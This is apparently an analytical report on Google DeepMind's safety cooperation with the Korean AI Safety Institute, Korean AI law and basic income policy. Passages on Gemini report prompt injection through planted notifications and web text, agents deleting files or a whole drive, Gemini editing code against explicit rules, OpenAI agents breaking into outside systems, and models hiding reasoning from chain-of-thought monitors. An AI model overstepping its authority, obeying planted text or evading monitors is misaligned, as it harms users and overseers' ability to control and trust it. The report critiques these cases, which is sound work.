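Google DeepMind presented its work with the institute as a follow-up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver. Governments issued separate documents at the summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of international coordination. Google DeepMind wasn't citing this statement, which is about cooperation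 between governments.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company would assess a model's risks before release, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If it couldn't, it would "in the extreme" not develop or release the model. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and decides whether to hold it back.

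Despite their name, the commitments also give South Korea no special claim to information about Gemini. The companies agreed to share some unpublished details with trusted outsiders, including the government of the country where each company is headquartered. That country is the United States for Google and South Korea for Samsung and Naver.

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard the Seoul commitments are to enforce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a short first document on its safety about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the commitments include no procedure for deciding who was right.

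### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit and revised it in February and September 2025. Some details of the September version, the third, may be out of date because the company changes the framework often. The framework is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The third version has levels for help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation of people and for the automation of AI research. It also has a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

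A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind deals with this risk in four steps:

1. Staff give the model hacking problems in an isolated environment. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard problems from an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer and harder set.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which is lower than the critical level so that the company has time to prepare. Gemini 3 Pro was above the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.
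3. Once a model crosses the alert threshold, the company follows a response plan. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed it earlier in 2025, Google DeepMind decided to test hacking ability more often and to speed up its work on safeguards.
4. If a model reaches the critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google's own governance bodies have to approve it before the public release. The company also tightens security, since thieves who copied the model could remove its safeguards.

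The two scores in the first step are hard to interpret. A model that solves nearly every problem in one set and none in the next could be just short of the critical level or a long way from it. Joint research with the Korean institute could help resolve this, for example by adding problems of intermediate difficulty.

Governments have only a small part in the process. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to the public that safeguards haven't reduced, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities. It has not said whether the Korean institute would be one of them.

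In August 2026, Google was also preparing to transfer an AI responsibility team of about 90 people, which looks for such risks, from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division. The move would bring the team closer to the company's lobbyists. Some people at Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Korean safety researchers may therefore have some contacts who now work in the division that handles Google's relations with governments.

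### The Korean AI Safety Institute

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024. It tests AI systems and researches technology and policy to prevent harm, but it can't approve or stop a model's release. Kim Myung-joo said that the institute supplies evidence, and that companies and the government then decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions.

Its evaluation office has seven people, six who test models and one who works on law and standards, 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*. The testers check whether a model can help with hacking, whether it gives out dangerous biological information and whether users can get around its safeguards. The table shows figures that Lee Jeong-heon, a National Assembly member from the governing Democratic Party, obtained from the ministry and the institute, and figures Lee collected on other countries.

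| Country | Staff | Budget (won) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | 23.2 billion |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 in 2026 and about 200 later | More than 80 billion |
| Britain | About 200, more than half of them technical | 121.6 billion |

The staff figures exaggerate the gap, because the Korean institute also employs people outside the evaluation office. The budgets are a fairer comparison, and Britain's is still almost 14 times as large as South Korea's.

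The institute has five GPU servers, two of which it rents from a private cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little to test the largest models properly. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so one copy of the model would take up two of the five machines. Testing Gemini would require less of the institute's own hardware, because the model would run on Google's computers and the institute would only have to send it questions and tasks.

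Lee also wants to amend the law so that the institute controls its own budget and appointments. It is attached to ETRI, the public electronics institute that is helping to build K-Moonshot's AI scientist platform. The institute might have to evaluate a system that its parent organisation developed.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge the institute's work. ZDNet Korea reported that the institute kept its model evaluation results private from its opening until June 2026, when it decided to release them gradually, including results for open-source models. Testing open-source models is good practice for the staff because they can download them without asking the developer.

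Kim Myung-joo said in the interview that in its first two years the institute had evaluated the models in the government's programme for home-grown AI, taken part in checks of AI systems at the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before the systems were put to use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. To test an agent, he said, testers need to watch it use several tools in a virtual environment until it finishes a task. A test of hacking ability should therefore include finding a weakness, getting into the system and reaching the target. Such tests take longer and need many repetitions, which makes five servers an even tighter limit.

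The institute has asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could try out their models without risk to other systems. It also plans to open a website in early 2027 where people can report harm from AI. On 12 November the institute and the ministry enlisted 80 members of the public to report errors and dangers.

Kim Myung-joo would like specialised companies to handle evaluations in particular fields, rather than have the institute do every evaluation itself. Some such companies already exist. SelectStar, for instance, attacks its clients' AI services to find weaknesses, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026).

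South Korea hopes to serve as a neutral inspector of AI systems for the United States and China, which may be unwilling to let each other inspect their systems, 김 (2026) wrote in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. The agreement with Google DeepMind could help the institute's staff gain the necessary skills. But if they came to depend on an American company for training and models, China might doubt their neutrality.

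### The British research agreement

Google DeepMind has worked with the UK AI Security Institute since the institute was founded in November 2023, and the institute has tested the company's most capable models. The two signed a research memorandum in December 2025, the same day the company announced its broader agreement with the British government. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) promised joint publications and shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and named three subjects.

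The first subject is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it will cheat on a test, a person or another AI system can notice and step in. The second is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions but harms the user's wellbeing. For example, a companion chatbot might keep a lonely person talking all night. The third is how AI will affect employment. To help predict this, researchers will simulate tasks from real jobs and have experts score the tasks.

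The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists only two initial subjects, chains of thought and the economy. The two sides in Britain therefore also emphasised different things, but anyone can check in a few years whether they have published on either subject.

The work on chains of thought has become more urgent because newer kinds of model can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. In September 2026 Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, safety researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that developers could limit this hidden reasoning or show that they can monitor the new models equally well. Сизов (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* that their essay was among the first from the DeepMind Institute, a new forum for debate on AGI.

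The British institute tested models for two years and then expanded into joint research. South Korea is trying to start with joint research and move to testing later, which is harder. Researchers who have never worked with an unreleased frontier model have to rely on the company's description of what goes wrong with one. The Korean institute can test released versions of Gemini like any other customer, but by then the company has already decided to release them.

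### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, creates legal duties that the voluntary agreement doesn't. It applies to foreign companies if their services affect Korean users or the Korean market. Its strictest safety rules are for developers of AI systems that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

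A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 calculations, just over the threshold. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate includes only those parameters.

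Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science minister on how they have met these requirements. They don't have to give the Korean AI Safety Institute early access or wait for anyone's approval.

The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is less than two seconds of Alphabet's revenue. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the minister must first order it to correct the problem and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and would investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths. The earliest possible fine would come in January 2027.

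The Act's transparency rules cover Gemini, so Google has to tell Korean users that they are dealing with AI. It is less clear whether the safety duties apply. Google doesn't publish how much computation it uses for training. When the Act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model anywhere that met all three conditions for these duties. This is surprising, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used several times the computing threshold for Grok 4 in 2025. Either the ministry wanted official figures or it interpreted the other two conditions narrowly. Google's newest models are probably above the threshold, but there appears to be no public decision on them.

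Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued at a government seminar on 1 October that the law's categories are inadequate. He said rules based on computing power or on particular high-impact uses can't fully manage the risks of frontier AI, which is increasingly general and unpredictable, iNews24 reported. Those high-impact uses include hiring, lending, medicine and education. The government agency that handles the rules for them has eight people assigned to this work, all of whom also have other duties, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026).

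Stronger rules may follow. iNews24 reported that on 30 November legal experts presented plans for a separate law that would protect users of AI services, link fines to a company's revenue, and require foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. The industry objected that this would duplicate existing rules. Other governments are also replacing voluntary promises with legal duties. New York has begun registering companies for a safety law that takes effect in 2027, and Australia is preparing its own, according to 김.

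### Public skill or free credit for Google

Supporters of such agreements can argue that governments need them to learn how to test AI, because much of the knowledge is practical. For example, a model may fail a hacking test because the tester gave it poor tools or stopped it too early, and its developers are likely to notice such mistakes. A government without this experience might pass strict laws and still have to rely on the company to say whether a model complied.

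Britain is the best evidence for this view. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that Britain leads the world in evaluating AI, and 김 reports that in October Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, named it as the country to lead work on international safety standards. But Britain had access to unreleased models, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of £1.5 billion of national computing resources. A research agreement without these advantages may achieve much less.

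In return, the Korean institute could offer Google DeepMind testers who know which Korean slang, laws and public services a dangerous request might involve. Kim Myung-joo pointed out that a model that is safe in English can be less safe in Korean, so results from abroad aren't enough. A published safety evaluation of Gemini in Korean would be a modest project and would give the public some evidence that the cooperation was working.

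Critics can reply that Google gets a reputation for responsibility without giving up any control. The company can cite its work with a government safety institute whenever someone asks about risk, although the institute can't see a model early or stop its release. An institute that hopes for better access later may also hesitate to publish bad results. More broadly, 김 reported in September that the companies that build frontier models are increasingly shaping the tests and safety standards as well.

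The evidence for this criticism is mixed. The reported terms include no oversight, and the director's comments in November suggest that early access hadn't followed. But Google DeepMind mentioned the institute in only one sentence of its announcement and doesn't appear to have claimed that Korean officials had checked any of its models, so the company has not gained much credit so far. There is also no sign that the institute has held back criticism of Gemini for the sake of the partnership.

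The Korean government's own spending may limit the institute more than Google does. The ministry's proposed 2027 budget includes 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair because chips are expensive and safety research mostly needs people. Even so, the 27.4 billion won must also cover work on deepfakes and ethics. After a lawmaker criticised the imbalance, the ministry planned to announce safety measures in December, according to *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (이데일리, 2026).

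In the United States, Google was one of six companies that signed voluntary commitments at the White House on outside audits and supervision by company boards, according to *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026). Hassabis proposed going further in an essay that Сизов summarised. He called for an American-led standards body to which developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Developers could later be required to pass its tests, some of them secret, before releasing frontier models in the United States. He also suggested that a serious enough danger might justify a coordinated slowdown.

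Hassabis supports early access and, eventually, a power to delay, but he would give both to a body led by the United States. South Korea would benefit if that body made Gemini safer everywhere. To check the results itself, South Korea would need a seat on the body or an agreement with Google that goes beyond research.

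## President Lee's question about Gemini acting without instructions

President Lee told Hassabis that he often used Gemini, then said, "I've heard that sometimes Gemini does things it wasn't instructed to do." He asked whether this was "a kind of bug" or had another explanation. He didn't claim to have seen this himself, or say who had told him or what Gemini had done. The Asia Business Daily quoted him in full but shortened the remark in its headline to "Gemini Sometimes Acts Unprompted", which presented something he had heard as his own claim.

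Hassabis said he was delighted that the president used Gemini. He said that foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, can produce results that go "in a slightly different direction" if the instructions aren't precise. He then spoke about the need for safeguards. He did not directly say whether the behaviour was a bug.

Lee Sung Jun's summary in Diplomacy Journal gives a rather different account. In it, the president jokes that Gemini "sometimes gives unexpected answers", and Hassabis responds by discussing malicious use and AI that makes its own decisions, with no mention of imprecise instructions. The difference matters because an unrequested action, such as messaging the wrong person, could have effects beyond the text on a user's screen.

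A later Korean source also suggests that the president was asking about Gemini's answers. 김 (2026) reported in *이준석 "통치 근거로 제미나이 드는 대통령, 대통령을 제미나이로 바꿔라"* that in October 2026 the opposition lawmaker Lee Jun-seok recalled the president chiding Gemini a few months earlier for sometimes giving 엉뚱한 답변, or off-the-mark answers. But the direct quotation is better evidence, because Lee Jun-seok was mocking the president from memory and Diplomacy Journal was paraphrasing. In every English version that The Asia Business Daily published, the president asks about things Gemini does.

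### Five possible meanings

What the president had heard could mean at least five things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Meaning | Example | Does imprecise wording explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unrequested or invented answer | A user asks when a law took effect, and Gemini makes up a date | Seldom |
| A reasonable guess at an unclear instruction | A user says "Tell Minji I'm late" and has two contacts called Minji; Gemini picks one | Yes |
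| A software fault | Gemini picks the right Minji, but the messaging app sends the text to someone else | No |
| Obedience to text planted by a third party | A user asks for a summary of a web page with hidden text that tells Gemini to forward the user's emails | No |
| An agent exceeding its authority | A user asks an agent to repair a program, and it changes the security settings to get the job done | Partly, if the user set no limits |

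Real cases are harder to sort, because users usually see only the result.

### Wrong and inconsistent answers

In August 2025, two months after President Lee took office, a tester gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an article on recent financial policy. The model kept saying that Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, was still in power, according to Economist Korea's *Still Yoon Seok-yeol's Government?*. Even after the tester explained that Lee had won the 2025 election, the model continued to describe him as the opposition leader.

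The tester's question was already very precise. The error more likely arose because Google had trained the model mostly on text from before the election, when Lee led the opposition, and that training outweighed a correction in the conversation. A web search would probably have helped more than rewording the question.

The wording of questions to Gemini mattered more in a political row in October 2026. The opposition objected when President Lee had the heads of two investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. He responded by posting Gemini's answer that keeping them out would contradict the law that places both agencies under the president. Kim Jae-won of the main opposition People Power Party asked Gemini whether their attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received the answer that it could create that impression.

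Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, reports both answers and another lawmaker's complaint that the president had obtained "a biased answer through a biased question". The answers are compatible, since a practice can be legal and still damage public trust. They differ because the two men asked different questions, which is roughly what one would expect from Hassabis's explanation.

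The same question can also produce different answers. In *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박* (HuffPost Korea), 김 (2026) found that Gemini gave a different answer each time it was asked about the cabinet meetings. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one partly at random. If Gemini had a 60% chance of answering "appropriate" and a 40% chance of answering "inappropriate", five people asking the identical question would all get the same verdict only about 9% of the time. Better wording can change these odds, but the answer would still depend partly on chance.

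### Messages that users didn't mean to send

A Korean case from January 2026 fits the president's words better, because Gemini took an action. An Android user said that Gemini had suddenly offered to send a "declaration" to one of the user's contacts and asked for confirmation. The user replied, "Why would you send that?", and Gemini sent it at once, according to The Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That*. Other users then described similar experiences, including one who said Gemini had tried to call the National Human Rights Commission. Another had wanted advice about a crush and said Gemini had tried to message the person. President Lee may have had such reports in mind, but nobody has established a connection.

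Google replied that the user might have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen. That would explain why the message was sent, but not why Gemini offered to send it. By the user's account, Gemini had received no instruction to send anything, not even an imprecise one.

Google's design may be part of the cause. Its help page, *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, invites users to ask for a message in any way that feels "natural and conversational". This is convenient, but Gemini has to infer whether a sentence is an order to send something or just part of the conversation, and it will sometimes be wrong. Google could reduce the risk by requiring users to tap a button before Gemini sends a message.

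To the user, an ordinary software fault can look much like Gemini acting without instructions. Android Authority's *Google Messages has a weird bug that's sending old texts* (2026) reported that in September 2026 some owners of Pixel and Samsung phones complained that Google's texting app was sending old texts to the wrong people, and that Google was working on a fix. An app can do this without any AI model, for example by attaching the wrong stored message to a new one.

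Attackers could also get Gemini's voice assistant to take actions that its user had not authorised. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach found that attackers could do this by planting instructions in notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). Google has since fixed the flaw.

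Such attacks are possible because a language model receives the user's request and the outside text together and can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Even when a user makes a clear request, such as "Read me my new notifications", Gemini could follow instructions that someone else has put in a notification.

### Coding agents

Coding agents can do more damage, because they can change and delete files on a user's computer. Ars Technica reported one such case in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Windows treats a move to a folder that doesn't exist as a rename, so each file took the name meant for the folder and replaced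 the one before it, until only the last was left.

The Register reported a larger loss in December 2025. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding program, had asked its agent to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files. The agent ran the delete command on his entire D: drive. He had switched on a mode that let the agent run most commands without asking him first. Google said it was investigating.

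Both requests were clear enough for a human assistant to carry out safely. There is no sign that either agent knowingly exceeded its authority to get the job done. Gemini CLI's mistake was closer to an invented answer, except that the agent acted on its false assumption instead of just stating it. Ordinary software around the model could have prevented both losses by checking that a folder exists before moving files into it and requiring the user's consent before deleting a whole drive.

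Complaints on Google's developer forum are harder to judge, because nobody has confirmed them. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user says they told Gemini not to write or change any code without an explicit command such as "Proceed", and that Gemini acknowledged the rule and then repeatedly broke it. In *Inquiry to official staff regarding gemini settings*, another user complains that Gemini can delete all the code when asked only to change a colour. If these accounts are accurate, Gemini exceeded its instructions even when they were precisely worded.

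A third complaint, *The gemini model modifies the code without the owner's permission*, is more ambiguous. The user objected to unauthorised changes, but had asked Gemini to write "implements, tasks" from a report. That request could plausibly be read as permission to start work.

The most serious known case involved OpenAI agents, which broke into an outside company's systems during a security test in July 2026. Unclear wording alone does not explain the break-in.

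### Why "bug" is a poor description

In ordinary software, a bug is usually a mistake in code that a programmer wrote. If a shop's website adds the delivery charge twice, an engineer can find the line responsible and correct it. Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and the training adjusts billions of numbers that together determine its answers. If the model edits files without permission, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

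Developers can train an agent on more examples of asking before acting, but this changes parameters that also affect its other behaviour. Too much of this training might make it ask permission to fix every typing error.

It is also hard to know when the problem has gone. Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* acknowledges that large language models "can be unpredictable". Google Cloud tells Korean developers that it is difficult to predict exactly what unintended output a model may produce, and advises them to test the model. But testing can miss rare failures. If an agent passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 failures in a million requests.

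"Bug" can be the right word, though. Gemini runs inside ordinary software, and a confirmation step that accepts "Why would you send that?" as a yes may have a bug in the usual sense. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind also used the word, calling one cause of Gemini's strange replies "an annoying infinite looping bug", according to AI Scroll's *Gemini Reliability Crisis*. Hassabis would have needed to know what the president had heard before he could say whether it was a bug.

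### How much precise instructions can do

Hassabis has good reason to emphasize instructions. People leave out most of what they want when they ask for something, because other people can fill in the rest. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, give the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend will pour a cup or buy one, and won't bring a bag of raw beans or take a stranger's cup. An AI agent may not make the same assumptions, and a small gap in a request matters more when the agent can spend money or delete files. Users can also set clear limits without waiting for Google to improve the model.

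His answer applies even more broadly if "we" included developers. In one version from The Asia Business Daily, he speaks of "the guidance we provide", and he said safeguards mattered in both using and developing AI. Developers give a model standing instructions, and in training they reward some behaviours and discourage others. If they reward a coding agent for finishing tasks and never penalise it for unrequested changes, it may learn to make them. On this reading, much of the responsibility for making the guidance precise lies with Google rather than with users like President Lee.

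But correct instructions can still lead to the wrong behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by DeepMind's Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes an agent in a virtual world that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow another player who knew the order. When the researchers replaced that player with one who visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points. The scoring was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow the other player rather than work out the order.

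Google has published a broader list of causes than Hassabis gave in Seoul. In October 2025, when it released a version of Gemini 2.5 for operating computers, it named misuse by users, unexpected model behaviour and planted instructions as separate risks. It also let developers require a user's confirmation before high-stakes actions.

This supports the second half of Hassabis's answer, on safeguards, more than the first. A limit on what an agent may do can protect the user whether an unwanted action results from a vague request, planted text or the model's own mistake. But the limit works only while it is switched on, and the Antigravity user had chosen to skip most confirmations because they slow the work down, as many users presumably would.

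Schneier and Raghavan want a measure of the gap between what people ask for and what they mean, because the major benchmarks measure only what AI can do. Researchers could test Hassabis's explanation in a similar way by giving an agent the same 100 tasks twice, once in everyday language and once with explicit limits, and counting how often it did something unauthorised each time. A fall from 20 cases to 2 would support his explanation, while a fall to only 15 would mean that most cases had another cause.

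The Korean AI Safety Institute and Google DeepMind could run this experiment in Korean as part of their planned research on safeguards. Korean speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence when context makes it clear. The everyday request 보내 줘 ("please send") specifies neither the message nor the recipient, so an agent has to infer both.

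## Basic income and the distribution of gains from AI

President Lee raised basic income while discussing unemployment with Hassabis. "I've been talking about basic income for over 20 years," he said, and asked whether now was the time people truly needed it. Hassabis agreed that basic income was necessary, according to Kim Yong-beom's press briefing.

Kim said Hassabis also wanted to consider having the state provide housing, education, transport and health care, "while incorporating the principles of capital markets". That wording comes from ANKASAM's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*, a repost of a Korea Herald report. The Asia Business Daily also reports that he mentioned linking support for workers to increases in robot productivity. Neither report explains how these ideas would work.

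Another report of the briefing, Lokmat Times' *S. Korea's President Lee, Google DeepMind CEO discuss responsible use of AI* (2026), does not mention basic income. In its account, which relies on the Yonhap news agency, Hassabis agrees only that the world needs a new economic model that redefines work and redistributes wealth. Kim probably mentioned both basic income and the new model, since The Asia Business Daily reported both, but someone can favour redistribution and still think basic income is a poor way to do it.

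Kim has since left the presidential office. 이데일리 reported in November that he had once caused controversy by proposing a "national dividend" for citizens.

### What Hassabis has said in public

Hassabis has been more guarded when speaking for himself. In late 2025 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that universal basic income might be "part of the solution", but there "might be way better systems", according to Versolexis' transcript of the interview, *The future of intelligence*. His example was a community whose members get credits to vote on what to fund, such as a playground or an extra classroom. People whose choices turned out well could get more influence over the next vote.

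In the spring of 2026 he made a different proposal in an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings. He said in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution* that pension funds or national sovereign wealth funds could buy shares in the big AI companies so that everyone would own a piece of them. He also suggested using the gains to provide infrastructure. The share purchases may be what Kim meant by "the principles of capital markets", and infrastructure is close to public services. The idea about robot productivity has no obvious counterpart in either interview.

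In a July post after the Seoul visit, quoted by Reece (2026), Hassabis asked what new economic models people would need in a "post-scarcity world". Quartz quotes him as calling fair distribution "more of a political question". None of these statements goes as far as the agreement Kim reported. Hassabis seems to regard basic income as one reasonable option among several, and he has not publicly backed a particular payment, tax or Korean scheme.

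### What counts as basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual, without a means test or a work requirement. Mureithi (2026) uses much the same definition in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes the idea. Politicians often use the name for schemes that lack one or more of these features.

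| Policy | What people receive | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash | Everyone |
| Free basic services | Housing, education, transport or health care | Everyone |
| Dividend from publicly owned shares | Cash that depends on profits and share prices | Everyone |
| Means-tested aid | Cash or services | People below an income limit |
| Negative income tax | Cash that shrinks as earnings rise | People below a certain income |
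| Participation income | Regular cash | People who do an approved activity |

A robot tax could pay for any of these policies. The government might charge companies for each robot or give them a smaller tax break for buying one. South Korea reduced its tax break for automation in 2017, which some newspapers called the world's first robot tax.

Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* distinguishes between a sovereign wealth fund, which the government owns, and "universal basic capital", which gives each person assets of their own. A government short of money could cut the dividend from its own fund much more easily than it could take back shares from millions of voters.

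The negative income tax is closely related to basic income. For example, the state might guarantee 250,000 won a month and withdraw 50 won for every 100 won a person earns. Someone with no earnings would get the full amount, someone who earns 300,000 won would get 100,000, and the payment would stop at earnings of 500,000. A basic income of 250,000 won with a 50% tax on earnings up to 500,000 won would have the same effect. The person who earns 300,000 won would receive 250,000 and pay 150,000 in tax, for the same net gain of 100,000.

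Google DeepMind's economists lean towards a negative income tax. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare eleven policies. A research paper with the same title assesses 24 and recommends a strategy built around a negative income tax, with targeted industrial policy as well. The paper used an automated system of several agents to evaluate the policies, so the recommendation depends partly on the agents' judgement.

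### President Lee's record

Financial News' *Lee pushes ahead with basic income plan* (2026) traces President Lee's advocacy to his time as mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul. He became mayor in 2010, so his record in office is shorter than the 20 years he mentioned. He has introduced or promoted several payments since then, but none is a full basic income.

| Scheme | Payment | Difference from basic income |
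|---|---|---|
| Seongnam youth dividend, from 2016 | Up to 1 million won in local vouchers | Only for 24-year-olds, for one year |
| Gyeonggi youth basic income, from 2019 | 250,000 won a quarter in local currency | Only for 24-year-olds, for one year |
| Gyeonggi disaster basic income, 2020 | 100,000 won | A single payment |
| Rural pilots in Cheongsong and Yeongyang | 200,000 won a month in local vouchers | Only for residents of chosen areas |
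| Health ministry pilot planned for 2027 | Not decided | Requires socially useful activity |

When Lee became the Democratic Party's presidential candidate in October 2021, he promised a universal basic income. Moon's *Lee Jae-myung Advances to Presidential Election... 'Basic Income Controversy' Inevitable* reports that he wanted South Korea to be the first country in the world to have one. He planned to reach 1 million won a year for everyone by the end of his term, with more for young adults, but he narrowly lost the election.

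In the 2025 campaign, Lee Jae Myung promised a broader "basic society" instead. Asia Economy's *Lee Jae Myung Unveils Vision for Basic Society* lists income support for each stage of life, care, housing and access to AI. These are mostly services and targeted payments. His party hoped to pass a framework law for it in the first half of 2026, but on 21 July the lawmaker Park Joo-min was still calling on the National Assembly to speed it up, according to Newspim.

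The rural pilots are the closest to basic income. President Lee visited both counties on 31 October 2026, and Asia News Agency reported that their populations had grown by more than 5% since the government chose them. Shopkeepers said sales had risen, which is unsurprising because residents have to spend the vouchers locally. People who move to Cheongsong for the money leave somewhere else, so the population growth is less impressive than it looks, and nobody would have a reason to move for the money if every county paid the same amount.

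President Lee wants to make the rural payments permanent and extend them. *Lee calls for permanent rural basic income expansion* (Seo, 2026) reports that Lee proposed funding them with an agricultural tax whose revenue had surged with the stock market. The tax would be a risky source for a permanent payment, since its revenue could fall as quickly as it rose.

The government has linked the health ministry's pilot most directly to AI. It expects AI to cause structural unemployment, and it wants to start with young and middle-aged adults because existing benefits mainly cover children and the elderly. But officials worry that people might stop looking for work, so they prefer a participation income, according to Asia Economy's *Government Launches Institutionalization of Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Income'*. The ministry would have to decide which activities count and check that people do them,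 which a true basic income wouldn't require.

### Thirty per cent of a Korean Nvidia

In early 2025, while still opposition leader, Lee proposed something closer to a dividend. He said that if South Korea had a company like Nvidia and the people owned 30% of it, the country might not need to rely so much on taxes. Asia Economy's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"* describes his remark as part of a conversation about how the public could share in AI's productivity.

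Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of what such a stake might be worth. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the company made a profit of about $73 billion but paid only about $834 million in dividends. A 30 per cent stake would have earned about $5, or 7,000 won, per South Korean for the year. If Nvidia had paid out its entire profit, each person would have received about 50,000 won a month, but the company would have had none of that year's profit left to invest. The state could also sell shares as they rose in value, though it would then own less of the company.

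Lee Kwang-jae, who chairs the National Assembly's budget committee, would rather give citizens assets of their own. Lee wants the state to invest 100 million won for every newborn, 김 reported in Financial News in October 2026. The money would help pay for housing, education or a business in early adulthood, and later for old age. With 238,000 births a year, as in 2024, the plan would cost about 24 trillion won a year. Because it covers only newborns, it would not help a 45-year-old who lost a job to AI in 2030.

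### The argument for basic income

The usual case for basic income as a response to AI depends on four claims:

1. AI will displace much of the work that people are paid to do.
2. Most of the gains will go to a small number of owners.
3. The state can tax enough of those gains.
4. Cash is the best form of support.

The first two could be true even if basic income is the wrong answer, because a state might be unable to collect the money or might do more good by building homes.

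### Will AI displace much paid work?

In Seoul, Hassabis predicted AGI within five years and perhaps by 2030, when President Lee's term ends. The following month, he thought it could arrive in four years or even sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He had given a timeline of five to ten years in the interview with Fry, but he told Stebbings that his view had not really changed since 2010, when DeepMind's founders expected AGI to take about 20 years. He also called it "a very good chance", which is weaker than a firm prediction.

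The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and people with strong forecasting records, found much longer timelines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

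The two milestones differ, because an AI with all human cognitive abilities might be no better than an average lawyer, and the institute asked about one that beats nine lawyers out of ten. That difference could explain a gap of a few years, but probably not 17 to 20. Hassabis knew more than most of the panel about what the leading laboratories were building. He also ran one of them, and a forecast of imminent AGI helps such a company attract staff and investment.

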